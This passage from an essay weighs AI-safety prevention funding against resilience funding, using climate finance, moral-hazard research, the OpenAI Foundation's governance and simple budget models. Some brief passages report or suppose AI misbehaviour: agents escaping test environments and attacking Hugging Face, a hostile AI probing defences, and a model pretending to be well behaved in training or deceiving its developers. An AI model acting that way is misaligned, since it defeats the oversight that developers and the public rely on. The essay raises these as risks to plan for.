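The climate argument for putting mitigation first therefore applies only partly to AI safety. Climate mitigation deserves outside money partly because its benefits are global, but DNA screening and outbreak detection also have global benefits. A fund meant to pay for such benefits has almost as much reason to support these defences as to support alignment research. Support for displaced workers has mostly local benefits, as a sea wall does, although trials of it can help governments everywhere.

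Poor countries complicate this for AI, as they do for climate change. If a town in a poor country lost its call centres to foreign software, helping it would resemble international funding for climate adaptation. The case for helping is largely about fairness, so it doesn't depend on showing that the rest of the world would benefit.

### Where the comparison fails

Most climate damage builds up gradually. The average sea level rises by a few millimetres a year, so a city can build a wall, watch how it performs and raise it later. Some changes could be abrupt or irreversible, but even the collapse of a large ice sheet would probably take centuries. But an engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks, and a permanent loss of human control over AI would leave nobody able to try again. People would have to buy defences against these dangers before the first disaster, so the advice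 based on climate modelling, to cut emissions now and adapt more as the damage grows, would be a poor guide to when to fund them.

Job losses are more like climate damage in this respect. If AI replaces office workers over several years, governments can see which policies help the first workers affected and adjust them for the rest. The climate comparison is therefore more useful for adaptation to disruption than for defences against catastrophe, where pandemics are a closer match.

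Defences against attackers also differ from sea walls because attackers can study them and adapt. A criminal can look for the one DNA supplier that skips its checks, and a hostile AI system could search for weaknesses much faster. A defence that works in its first year may fail in its third because attackers have learned about it. A fund that pays for such defences should budget for continued tests and updates, which can cost more over time than the original project.

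In the climate models, emission cuts reduce the value of adaptation, but in AI safety, prevention can sometimes increase it. Delaying the release of a dangerous AI model, for example, can make defences more valuable by giving hospitals more time to repair their software. Once everyone has made the repairs, a further delay is worth less. Whether prevention and adaptation help or replace each other depends on which projects the fund is comparing.

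Measurement is the hardest difference to get around. Climate funders can count emissions in tonnes. By July 2026 the Green Climate Fund estimated that its projects had cut, avoided or absorbed the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a final target of 540 million. The fund measures adaptation in people reached, hectares under better management and the value of protected property. It can compare two solar projects by their cost per tonne, but it has no common unit for comparing either with a project that protects a village.

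AI safety funders have no equivalent of the tonnes of emissions that climate funds count. They can't measure how much a grant changes the chance of catastrophe, and the results they can count, such as DNA orders refused by suppliers or workers who find jobs, can't be compared on a common scale.

### Three ways to organise the money

Governments or donors who want to support both prevention and adaptation can create separate funds, give each a fixed share of one fund, or make all projects compete for the same money. Climate and pandemic finance offer some evidence on each of these options.

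**Separate funds** let staff specialise and let donors choose what they pay for. *Climate Finance Thematic Briefing* (Watson, Schalatek and Evéquoz, 2026) reports that the Clean Technology Fund, which supports mitigation, has approved $6.5 billion for 193 projects, mostly as loans to a small number of emerging economies. A fund built to make large loans to power companies would be a poor choice to run village flood defences.

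Keeping adaptation money in its own fund also stops anyone from spending it on mitigation, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be any money. The Adaptation Fund has struggled to raise the $300 million it wanted for 2026, according to GCF Watch's *10 Years into funding, Green Climate Fund Seeks to Update its Strategic* (2026). Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that donors at COP31 pledged about $50 million towards the fund's target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029. By comparison, donors have pledged $10.64 billion to the Green Climate Fund for 2024 to 2027, according to a Climate Funds Update briefing. A separate AI resilience fund could be just as short of money if donors cared mainly about alignment.

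**Fixed shares** protect the less popular aim inside a larger fund. The Green Climate Fund has raised adaptation to half of its portfolio by face value, whereas the OECD estimated that adaptation received about a quarter of climate finance as a whole. The fixed-share rule probably helped, though the fund also attracts applicants and donors who already care about adaptation. About 62 per cent of its adaptation money goes to particularly vulnerable countries, above the required minimum of 50 per cent.

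The disadvantage of a fixed share is that it can become outdated. If researchers discovered a much better way to align AI systems, a fund that had promised half its budget to resilience couldn't move much money to it. If good resilience proposals ran out, staff would be tempted to approve weak ones or stretch the definition. Aiming for a share over several years, as the Green Climate Fund does, gives staff some flexibility to wait for better projects. Setting a minimum share for each aim gives them more, because they can give the rest of the budget to whichever aim has the better applications. Under either rule, the fund needs to decide in advance how it will count loans, projects that serve both aims and money it hasn't yet paid out.

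**Ranking everything together** would get the most from a budget if staff could measure all the benefits in the same way. They would fund the best project, then the next best, until the money ran out, whether each was prevention or adaptation. The Pandemic Fund does roughly this, since countries compete for the same money and experts score their proposals. But the fund had already set priorities that determined which kinds of work were likely to score well.

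A single ranking also favours projects whose results are easy to count. The choice of measure would decide which proposals won. If staff ranked them by the strength of their evidence, a training college could beat an alignment group that had only a promising theory, but the college would almost never win if they ranked by the number of lives that might be at stake.

Ranking projects makes more sense when they share an aim, such as reducing the chance of catastrophe or raising displaced workers' incomes. A fund that pays for both kinds of work could therefore give each aim its own budget and rank projects only within that budget, but its board would still have to decide how large each budget should be.

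## Does paying for resilience weaken prevention?

Separate budgets stop prevention and resilience from competing for the same money, but spending on one could still affect the other. If people believe that society can cope with dangerous AI, they may put less pressure on companies to make it safe. AI companies may favour resilience because it leaves most of the work to others and lets them keep selling their products. Grants for work on how AI affects jobs or children could win allies for stricter rules, or draw attention away from catastrophic risks.

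### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when protection against its consequences is available. The term comes from insurance. Someone with an insured bicycle, for example, may be less careful about locking it. Resilience spending could similarly lead voters and officials to demand fewer restrictions on AI, and developers to spend less on safeguards because they expect accidents and attacks to do less harm.

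Climate campaigners had a similar worry about adaptation. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate change, recalls that adaptation was for years "close to a dirty word". In 1992 Al Gore, then a US senator, called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness, an arrogant faith in our ability to react in time".

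By 2008 Gore had changed his mind, and he told *The Economist* that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. In his 2013 book *The Future*, he wrote that he had been right to expect climate deniers to offer adaptation as an alternative to cutting emissions, but wrong not to see at once the moral duty to do both.

Researchers have tested whether learning about climate adaptation weakens support for emission cuts by giving some people information about adaptation and comparing their support with other people's. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, found little sign that the information lowered Americans' support. Urban, Vačkářová and Badura (2021) studied four countries and reached the conclusion that gives their paper its title, *Climate adaptation and climate mitigation do not undermine each other*.

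Supporting a policy in a survey costs nothing, so Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2016) used real money in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. They recruited more than 650 people in Germany and told some of them about a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. All participants could then pay to offset carbon emissions. Those told about the proposal bought more offsets than the others, perhaps because such a drastic remedy made the problem seem more serious.

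Other studies did find moral hazard. *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies* (Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 984 American adults. Reading about machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air made climate change seem less threatening, and people who felt less threatened were less willing to support emission cuts. Reading about planting forests did not have this effect.

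In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in making policy. Participants were less likely to support a carbon tax if they could also choose a cheap alternative, signing households up for green electricity unless they opted out. This effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the alternative would achieve.

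A cheap technical fix therefore seems more likely to weaken support for prevention than a reminder that people must prepare for serious harm would. A fund could reduce this risk by saying plainly what each defence can't do. When announcing a new pathogen detector, for example, it could explain that the detector gives earlier warning of an outbreak but doesn't stop anyone from starting one.

None of these experiments concerned AI. For moral hazard to make a resilience grant harmful, people would have to hear about the grant and believe the defence would work. Their support for strict rules would have to fall enough to change what governments or companies did. The extra danger would then have to outweigh the protection. The experiments mostly measure changes in opinion, so they provide little evidence about the later steps.

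The last condition depends on how good the defence is, and the worst case is a weak defence that people mistake for a strong one. If a defence removes a share r of the harm from an attack, its benefit disappears once attacks become 1/(1 − r) times as likely. A defence that removes 10 per cent of the harm loses all its value if attacks become about 11 per cent more likely, while one that removes 90 per cent is still worthwhile unless attacks become ten times as likely.

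### How companies respond to protection

Companies may respond differently from the public because they can calculate what a safeguard saves them. Banks offer some evidence. Many governments promise to repay depositors if a bank fails, so depositors have less reason to avoid a reckless bank. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache's *Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (2002) examined 61 countries between 1980 and 1997. Those with explicit deposit insurance tended to have more banking crises, especially if regulation and other institutions were weak. AI companies have no similar guarantee, but the study suggests that protecting the public can encourage firms to take risks.

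In the earlier example, a safeguard costs an AI company $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Suppose the law makes the company pay for a share of any harm it causes, and the company adopts the safeguard only if doing so reduces its expected payments by more than $100 million. A charity then funds a resilience programme that halves the harm from a model without the safeguard. The table shows how much harm remains.

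| Share of harm the company pays for | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1 billion; no safeguard | $500 million; no safeguard |
| 15% | None; company adopts safeguard | $500 million; no safeguard |
| 50% | None; company adopts safeguard | None; company adopts safeguard |

The programme prevents $500 million of harm if the company pays for 5 per cent of the harm, because the company would not have adopted the safeguard anyway. If the company pays for 15 per cent, the programme backfires. It cuts what the safeguard would save the company from $150 million to $75 million, so the company drops the safeguard. Raising the company's share above 20 per cent would make the safeguard worth buying again, so good defences can make strict liability more important.

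AI companies today probably resemble the company in the first row, because they would pay for only a small part of the harm from a pandemic or a large cyberattack. Reputation, competition and the views of their staff also affect what they spend on prevention. A single grant is unlikely to change these incentives much, but a government could change them a great deal if it relaxed its rules because hospitals seemed better prepared.

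### Resilience and the developer's interests

Resilience spending can help a developer even if it doesn't make anyone careless. A safeguard may hurt the developer by delaying a product or making it less useful. When hospitals repair their software and health agencies buy vaccines, the developer can keep selling the product that made those precautions more urgent.

In *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, Heath (2026) interviewed Zaremba for the newsletter Sources about the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme. "There is no way to align fire," Zaremba said, adding that the same was true of electricity and that people needed to be resilient to the outcomes. Heath took Zaremba's use of the word "resilience" to mean that OpenAI was comfortable presenting AI's advance as inevitable and as something for society to withstand.

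The Foundation's published case for resilience doesn't go that far. In it, Zaremba defends alignment research and calls for independent institutions to evaluate AI models. His historical examples also support rules for developers. He lists insulated wires, circuit breakers and a national code for electrical work among the things that made electricity safer. These changed the technology itself and how people installed it, as well as helping the people around it.

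The Foundation's wealth still gives it a reason to prefer remedies that don't slow OpenAI down. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign update by staff at Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, values the Foundation's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion. If strict safety rules reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, about twice what it planned to spend on grants in a year. The Foundation also receives more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). This conflict of interest would exist even if all its staff cared only about the public.

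Critics doubt that the OpenAI Foundation can act independently. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) quotes Catherine Bracy of the non-profit TechEquity, who calls the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Some critics called OpenAI's $2 million programme of grants for research on AI harms "grantwashing". They feared that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest and discourage independent study of the largest dangers. OpenAI had also subpoenaed the internal communications of several non-profits that criticised it, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk.

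Before OpenAI reorganised, Public Citizen's *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit, ‘Conflicted and Compromised’ OpenAI Nonprofit Cannot Be Allowed* asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to send the money to a new charity with no ties to the company. California did something similar in the 1990s, when non-profit health insurers became for-profit companies and their charitable assets went to separately governed foundations, such as the California Endowment. A separate charity could also have sold its OpenAI shares, which would have removed most of the financial conflict.

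Taylor, who chairs both boards, has defended the connection by arguing that the Foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. That is true, but having more money doesn't mean the Foundation would pay for work that might reduce the company's value.

At least one grant doesn't seem to have silenced its recipient. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000 with no limits on its advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities. PICO belongs to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition that monitors the Foundation, and planned to remain an active member. One case can't show whether other groups soften their criticism because they hope for a grant.

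A different problem arises if the Foundation pays for something OpenAI would otherwise have bought. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain points out that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money without adding anything to the project.

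### Who governs the OpenAI Foundation

The Foundation gives away money and also controls the company that produces its wealth, and these two jobs can conflict. It appoints all the company's directors and can replace them. But the two boards have nearly the same members, as a commenter explains under Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). Nine people sit on both, including Taylor and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

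The agreements that allowed the company to reorganise require its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. The agreements also let the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee demand changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more information had caused others.

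Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes from its test environments before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

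The agreements also required the Foundation to have, by late October 2026, a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the American government on testing AI models. He joined the safety committee and can observe the company's board meetings but not vote. In his government job, he will take no part in OpenAI matters or any model evaluations.

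Christiano doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. In a statement mainly about permanent loss of control, he puts the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He says he owns no OpenAI shares, and he asks people to judge the company by results that outsiders can verify. One commenter replied that AI companies had already captured much of the safety community, and that an association with OpenAI would make honest criticism harder.

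These safeguards mostly concern the company's models, and outsiders can see much less of how the board handles conflicts over grants. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. One useful test is whether the Foundation funds people who propose rules that OpenAI opposes. Another is whether it funds research into slower AI development as readily as it funds air filters.

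Individual grants can have safeguards of their own. The Foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a non-profit that looks for unfamiliar pathogens by reading the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio hopes to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from 14 days to three. If cases doubled every three days, a warning 11 days earlier would come when the outbreak was about a thirteenth as large.

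SecureBio also tests OpenAI's models for biological dangers, so the grant could have given it a reason to be lenient. SecureBio says that the money can pay only for detection, that a separately led team with its own budget tests the models, and that the grant doesn't restrict what anyone there can publish. These rules prevent direct interference, but SecureBio could still be lenient in the hope of a second grant. A longer initial grant or a mix of donors would weaken that incentive.

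Funding for prevention can create similar conflicts of interest. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund takes money from the companies whose models its grantees study. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Leicht says in *The Flood* that upcoming share listings could turn many more AI company employees into safety donors. A donor with shares in one company might prefer to fund research that makes its products safer instead of a campaign for a pause, or might welcome rules that hurt a competitor.

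The source of the money is therefore a reason to look at what a donor leaves out, but not a general reason to choose prevention over resilience. The OpenAI Foundation also funds model safety, so it isn't replacing prevention entirely with resilience, though it hasn't said how much of the programme's money goes to model safety.

### Would broader work win allies?

Preventing catastrophe may require laws, and laws require political support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the people most worried about extinction are too few to win alone. A March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects concerns about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres to draw far larger crowds.

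Surveys support his view of what worries people. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites one by Anthropic in which 64 per cent of respondents were concerned about job loss. AI escaping human control came last among the concerns, at 27 per cent. McCoy thinks these worries both arise because a few companies are gaining great power without much public control. Someone who wants those companies to answer to the public for layoffs might also support tests for dangerous models.

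A 2025 vote in the US Senate shows how such an alliance can help. Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a compromise, then withdrew her support because it didn't do enough to protect children and others. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Two months later, California's legislature passed SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

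Concern about children therefore helped keep a state law on catastrophe possible. Another reason for the vote was that many governors and senators objected to states losing powers. The alliance also only had to block a proposal, which is easier for a broad group than agreeing on a new law.

A year later, Leicht writes, many of the same groups faced a possible compromise. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have created a national version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI, made them easier to enforce, and given the government's AI testing centre more money. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development.

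Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings but didn't mention the draft's safety measures. Leicht argues that the safety groups' allies, including unions and child-safety campaigners, would never have accepted giving up some state laws in return for better protection against catastrophe. The alliance had formed to protect state laws, so it couldn't easily consider such a trade.

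This is the best example of how a coalition can turn attention away from catastrophe, but Leicht concedes that the draft would probably have failed anyway. He also says it was reasonable for the groups to wait for a better offer as the public became more worried about AI. Whether waiting was a mistake depends on whether that offer comes before the danger.

Leicht would prefer many separate safety organisations, each able to talk to a different political camp. A Republican who worries about national security might listen to one group, and a Democrat who worries about corporate power to another. The groups could disagree about jobs and copyright while supporting the same tests for dangerous models. This could bring some of the benefits of a broad coalition without requiring every ally to agree to every demand, although the groups might also compete over which safety rules to support.

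People can probably worry about both kinds of harm at once. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi reported three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments mainly tested whether catastrophe distracts from present harms, while Leicht worries about the reverse. His example also concerned negotiations between organised groups, so a change in public opinion might not have altered the result.

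The coalition argument also supports only some resilience grants. A training college that helps 500 people find jobs may improve their lives without persuading any of them to campaign for AI regulation. A union or parents' group that already lobbies on AI is more likely to become an ally. Before making a grant for this reason, a fund could ask whether the group would support a specific rule against catastrophic risk, and whether it would keep supporting the rule if offered a concession on its own issue in return for dropping it.

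### Documented effects and conjecture

The conflict of interest is the best documented of these problems, because the Foundation's shares and overlapping boards are on public record. It is not known whether the conflict has changed which grants the Foundation makes. Experiments show that moral hazard can change opinions about climate policy, though learning about adaptation alone usually does not change them. There is no comparable evidence that AI companies have weakened their safeguards because of a resilience grant. The evidence on political effects comes from a few cases. The Senate vote supports building a broad coalition, while the dispute over the Great American AI Act shows a drawback of doing so.

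Funders could learn more about whether resilience work weakens prevention at little expense. Researchers could repeat the climate experiments with descriptions of AI defences and ask participants about rules for developers. Watchdogs could record each time a company cites resilience work when it opposes a safety law. If companies began to do this often, funders would have a reason to publish the limits of the defences they pay for and to support such laws openly.

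## How should a fixed budget be divided?

A grantmaker who wants to fund both prevention and resilience must decide how much to give each. Economists have studied a household version of this problem since the 1970s, and researchers on existential risk have built similar models for human extinction. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into these models, so they can't settle the question, but they can show which numbers matter most and how harmful a mistake about each would be.

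### Making a loss less likely or smaller

Ehrlich and Becker's *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972) distinguishes two ways to prepare for a loss besides buying insurance. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, and self-insurance makes it smaller. Replacing old wiring makes a house fire less likely, while installing sprinklers limits the damage. If there is a 2 per cent chance of a fire that would do $300,000 of damage, the expected loss is $6,000. Halving either the chance or the damage lowers it to $3,000, so someone who cares only about the expected loss should choose whichever is cheaper.

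Most people also care about the worst case. If the house burns down despite the new wiring, the owner loses both the house and the money spent on the wiring. Sprinklers help when there is a fire, so a cautious owner might pay somewhat more for them.

*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applied the distinction between self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, and self-insurance, which makes it smaller, to whole countries. In work on AI, alignment research is self-protection and unemployment benefits are self-insurance. Defences against catastrophe can be either, depending on the loss. A stock of vaccines is self-insurance against a pandemic because it reduces the number of deaths, but it is self-protection against human extinction because it can only make extinction less likely, not less severe.

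### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, set out the same three layers of defence that Founders Pledge uses for AI: prevention, response and resilience. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance of a catastrophe, g is the chance that it becomes global if it happens, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. If c is 10 per cent, g is 20 per cent and e is 5 per cent, then p is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of the three halves p.

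Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask how many times they could halve each probability, not how many percentage points they could remove. Cutting c from 10 to 5 per cent has the same effect on p as cutting e from 5 to 2.5 per cent, although it removes twice as many points. A probability close to 100 per cent is often very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, for example, the damage would almost certainly be global, so it makes more sense to pay for deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies than for stopping the damage from spreading.

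Two grants that reduce extinction risk equally can differ greatly in their effect on smaller disasters. Halving c halves the number of catastrophes of every size, whereas halving e saves lives only after a global catastrophe has happened. A fund that also wants to prevent deaths in smaller disasters therefore has an extra reason to favour the earlier layers.

The model also helps explain why misuse and loss of control may call for different budgets. A virus released by terrorists has to spread from person to person, which gives health services several chances to slow it, and it may never reach isolated communities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an AI agent trying to kill everyone could anticipate people's plans to survive. In that case g and e might both be close to 100 per cent, and most of the useful work would be prevention.

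They conclude that a large budget should usually go to all three layers, because improvements to each layer get more expensive as more are made. A small budget may run out while one layer still offers better value than the others. They don't calculate a split, which would require assumptions about how much each layer improves with money.

### An example with 100 to spend

The following example is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. It has only two layers: prevention, and resilience in the sense of defences against catastrophe. Other funders already spend 50 on prevention and 10 on resilience. A new fund has 100, in the same units, and gives x to prevention and y to resilience. The share of the original risk that remains is

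R = (1 + x/50)^(−1) × (1 + y/10)^(−0.5)

The exponents describe how effectively spending reduces risk. Prevention has an exponent of 1, so doubling total spending on it by all funders halves the risk, while resilience has an exponent of 0.5, so total spending on it has to quadruple to achieve the same reduction. Resilience is the less effective layer in this example, but it starts with much less money.

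An extra unit spent on prevention lowers the remaining risk by a fraction of about 1/(50 + x), and one spent on resilience lowers it by about 0.5/(10 + y), where x and y are the units the fund has already spent on each. Before the fund spends anything, these fractions are 2 per cent and 5 per cent, so the first money should go to resilience. Once resilience has received 15 units, its fraction falls to 2 per cent too. From then on, the fund should keep the two fractions equal, because if they differed, it could reduce the risk further by moving money to whichever use had the higher fraction. Economists call this the rule of equal marginal value.

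The fractions are equal when

50 + x = 2 × (10 + y)

With a budget of 100, the best split is about 57 for prevention and 43 for resilience. This leaves 20% of the original risk, compared with 33% if the fund spends everything on prevention and 30% if it spends everything on resilience.

A fund with only 15 to spend should give it all to resilience, which fits Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' point about small budgets. The best split also depends on what other funders spend. If they had spent 30 on each layer instead of 50 and 10, the best split would be 77 to 23. A fund that copied another fund's percentages could therefore divide its money badly even if both funds had the same goals.

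Small errors in the split, however, barely change the risk. An even split leaves almost the same risk as the best one, and 30/70 and 80/20 splits both leave a risk of 0.22. A board that agreed on the assumptions would have little reason to argue about the exact percentages.

### When resilience works less well

The assumptions matter much more. If the exponent for resilience is 0.05 instead of 0.5, doubling total spending on resilience lowers the risk by only about 3 per cent. The first unit spent on resilience then reduces the risk by 0.5 per cent, while the hundredth unit spent on prevention reduces it by 0.67 per cent. All the money should therefore go to prevention, although resilience is still more neglected. This case represents the view that the main danger is loss of control to AI that could overcome almost any defence.

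Another possibility is that resilience works as well as in the original example, but against only half the risk. That half might be misuse, and the other half loss of control to superhuman AI. The second factor in the formula becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + y/10)^(−0.5)

and the best split is about 84 to 16. Resilience gets so much less because half the risk is out of its reach, and that half makes up more and more of what remains as the danger from misuse shrinks. If resilience worked against less than about 13 per cent of the risk, it should get nothing.

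Prevention may also work against only part of the risk, since a company's filters can't stop a terrorist who uses an open model. If prevention worked against only half the risk and resilience against all of it, the best split would be about 22% for prevention and 78% for resilience.

The table shows how much of the original risk remains under each split if resilience works as in the original example, barely works, or works against only half the risk.

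| Prevention : resilience | Original example | Resilience barely works | Resilience works against half the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 84 : 16 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 57 : 43 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| 0 : 100 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

A board that chose the 57 to 43 split and was wrong about resilience could end up with more risk than if it had funded only prevention. The 84 to 16 split is close to the best result in every column. If the board thought the three sets of assumptions equally likely, that split would leave an average risk of 0.30, compared with 0.32 for 57 to 43 and 0.33 for prevention alone. These numbers are invented, and different ones would make a different split the cautious choice, but a board could run the same check on its own estimates.

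Founders Pledge is more optimistic about resilience than the assumptions in any column of this table. It argues that competition between companies and countries will make it increasingly hard to stop the release of dangerous AI, while work on resilience can build on existing methods of crisis management. In the example, if resilience were only as effective as prevention, with both exponents at 1, the best split would be 30 to 70. Founders Pledge supports its view with general reasoning and gives no measurements that a grantmaker could use to estimate an exponent.

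### Comparing resilient foods with AI safety

In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) tried to compare spending on artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety research with spending on preparation to produce resilient foods. These foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, need little or no sunlight, so they could keep people alive if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years.

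They used a Monte Carlo model, which picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a range of plausible ones, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. One version drew partly on a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. The other used estimates chosen by Sandberg, a co-author who then worked at Oxford. The table gives the average values of the main inputs for resilient foods.

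| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of full-scale nuclear war between Russia and the United States | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's long-term potential if it happened | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that planning and research would avert | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of the planning and research | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years for which the work would stay useful | 20 | 75 |

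The model's assumptions for AGI safety included a field of about 500 researchers, each costing about $6 million over a career. Another assumption was that doubling their work would avert about 3 per cent of the scenarios in which AGI causes an existential catastrophe, with a plausible range from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

Resilient foods came out ahead in both versions. In the survey version, even the hundred-millionth dollar spent on them had an 84 per cent chance of doing more good than another dollar spent on AGI safety. In Sandberg's version, the chance was 93 per cent. For the first dollars, the figures were 98 and 99 per cent. On average, the hundred-millionth dollar was six times as cost-effective as another dollar for AGI safety in the survey version and about four times as cost-effective in Sandberg's.

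Much of this result comes from the neglect of resilient foods. Denkenberger and colleagues put past spending on them at under $1 million and compared it with AGI safety funded at $3 billion. The rest depends heavily on the assumption that doubling AGI safety work would avert only 3 per cent of the bad scenarios, whereas doubling prevention halved the risk in the earlier example. If the true figure were 30 per cent, AGI safety would be ten times as valuable as in the model, and more valuable than the hundred-millionth dollar spent on food in both versions. The first dollars spent on food would still be much more valuable than AGI safety.

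The survey is a weak basis for such precise results. Denkenberger and colleagues sent it to 32 researchers and got eight replies, two from the paper's own authors. Four of the respondents were affiliated with ALLFED, which works on resilient foods and ran the survey. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the answers and say that uncertainty about the model itself greatly reduces their confidence.

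Three reviewers for The Unjournal, which publishes expert reviews of research, gave *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* overall marks of 40, 80 and 65 out of 100. Bates, the harshest, described Sandberg's version of the model as effectively a survey of one person. He also objected that the paper never compared resilient foods or AGI safety with doing nothing. A mediocre food programme could look excellent beside a poor estimate for AGI safety, and could come out ahead even if both did harm.

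Bates thought it absurd that about $86 million could prevent roughly 40 per cent of the damage from a full-scale nuclear war. The model seemed to assume that once scientists had developed the foods, people could produce and distribute them smoothly after the war. The paper's authors replied that their cost estimate was probably too low and that they had since raised it. They also said they wanted to attract more money to resilient foods, not to take money away from AGI safety.

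A cause can be the best use of the next dollar and still deserve less money in total than another cause. *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues) found 50 to 88 per cent confidence that spending about $40 million on preparing for a loss of industry would be more cost-effective than AGI safety. The paper still concluded that AGI safety was more important and should get more money overall. Similarly, a fund could give its next grant to a neglected defence and most of its budget to alignment research.

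### Layers that fail together

The formula p = c × g × e is correct even if the layers affect one another, because g and e describe how each layer performs after the earlier ones have failed. It is a mistake to estimate them from how the layers perform in ordinary conditions. A health service that handles most outbreaks well may fail in one started by a hostile AI, because an AI capable of escaping its developers' control might also shut down the hospitals' computers.

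In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much it can matter whether safety techniques fail together. They imagine ten techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is 1 in 10, the same as with only one technique.

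Even a modest connection between layers of protection can make them much more likely to fail together. Two independent layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time will both fail 1 per cent of the time. If half of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables both, they will both fail about 5 per cent of the time.

A single accident can disable several safeguards at once. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped a nuclear bomb that had four safety mechanisms. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recounts that the break-up made two of them ineffective and the fall disengaged a third. Multiplying the four mechanisms' separate failure rates would have badly underestimated the danger.

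Dung and Mai also examined which of seven conditions might cause each of seven alignment approaches to fail. The three approaches that are cheapest to add to today's training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, an AI system that learned early in training to pretend to be well behaved could undermine any of the three. The comparison is based on the researchers' judgement rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. They recommend that funders often choose a technique that fails under different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable than one that fails under the same conditions.

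The same reasoning supports spending some money on defences that don't rely on AI. An air filter still works if an AI model has deceived its developers. Defences that use AI may lose this advantage. If one model writes, protects and tests a hospital's software, it could miss the same flaw at every stage. Different models may also miss the same flaw. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of AI models, which found that their errors became more alike as the models became more capable. A fund could require grantees to have people, or a very different model, check the work.

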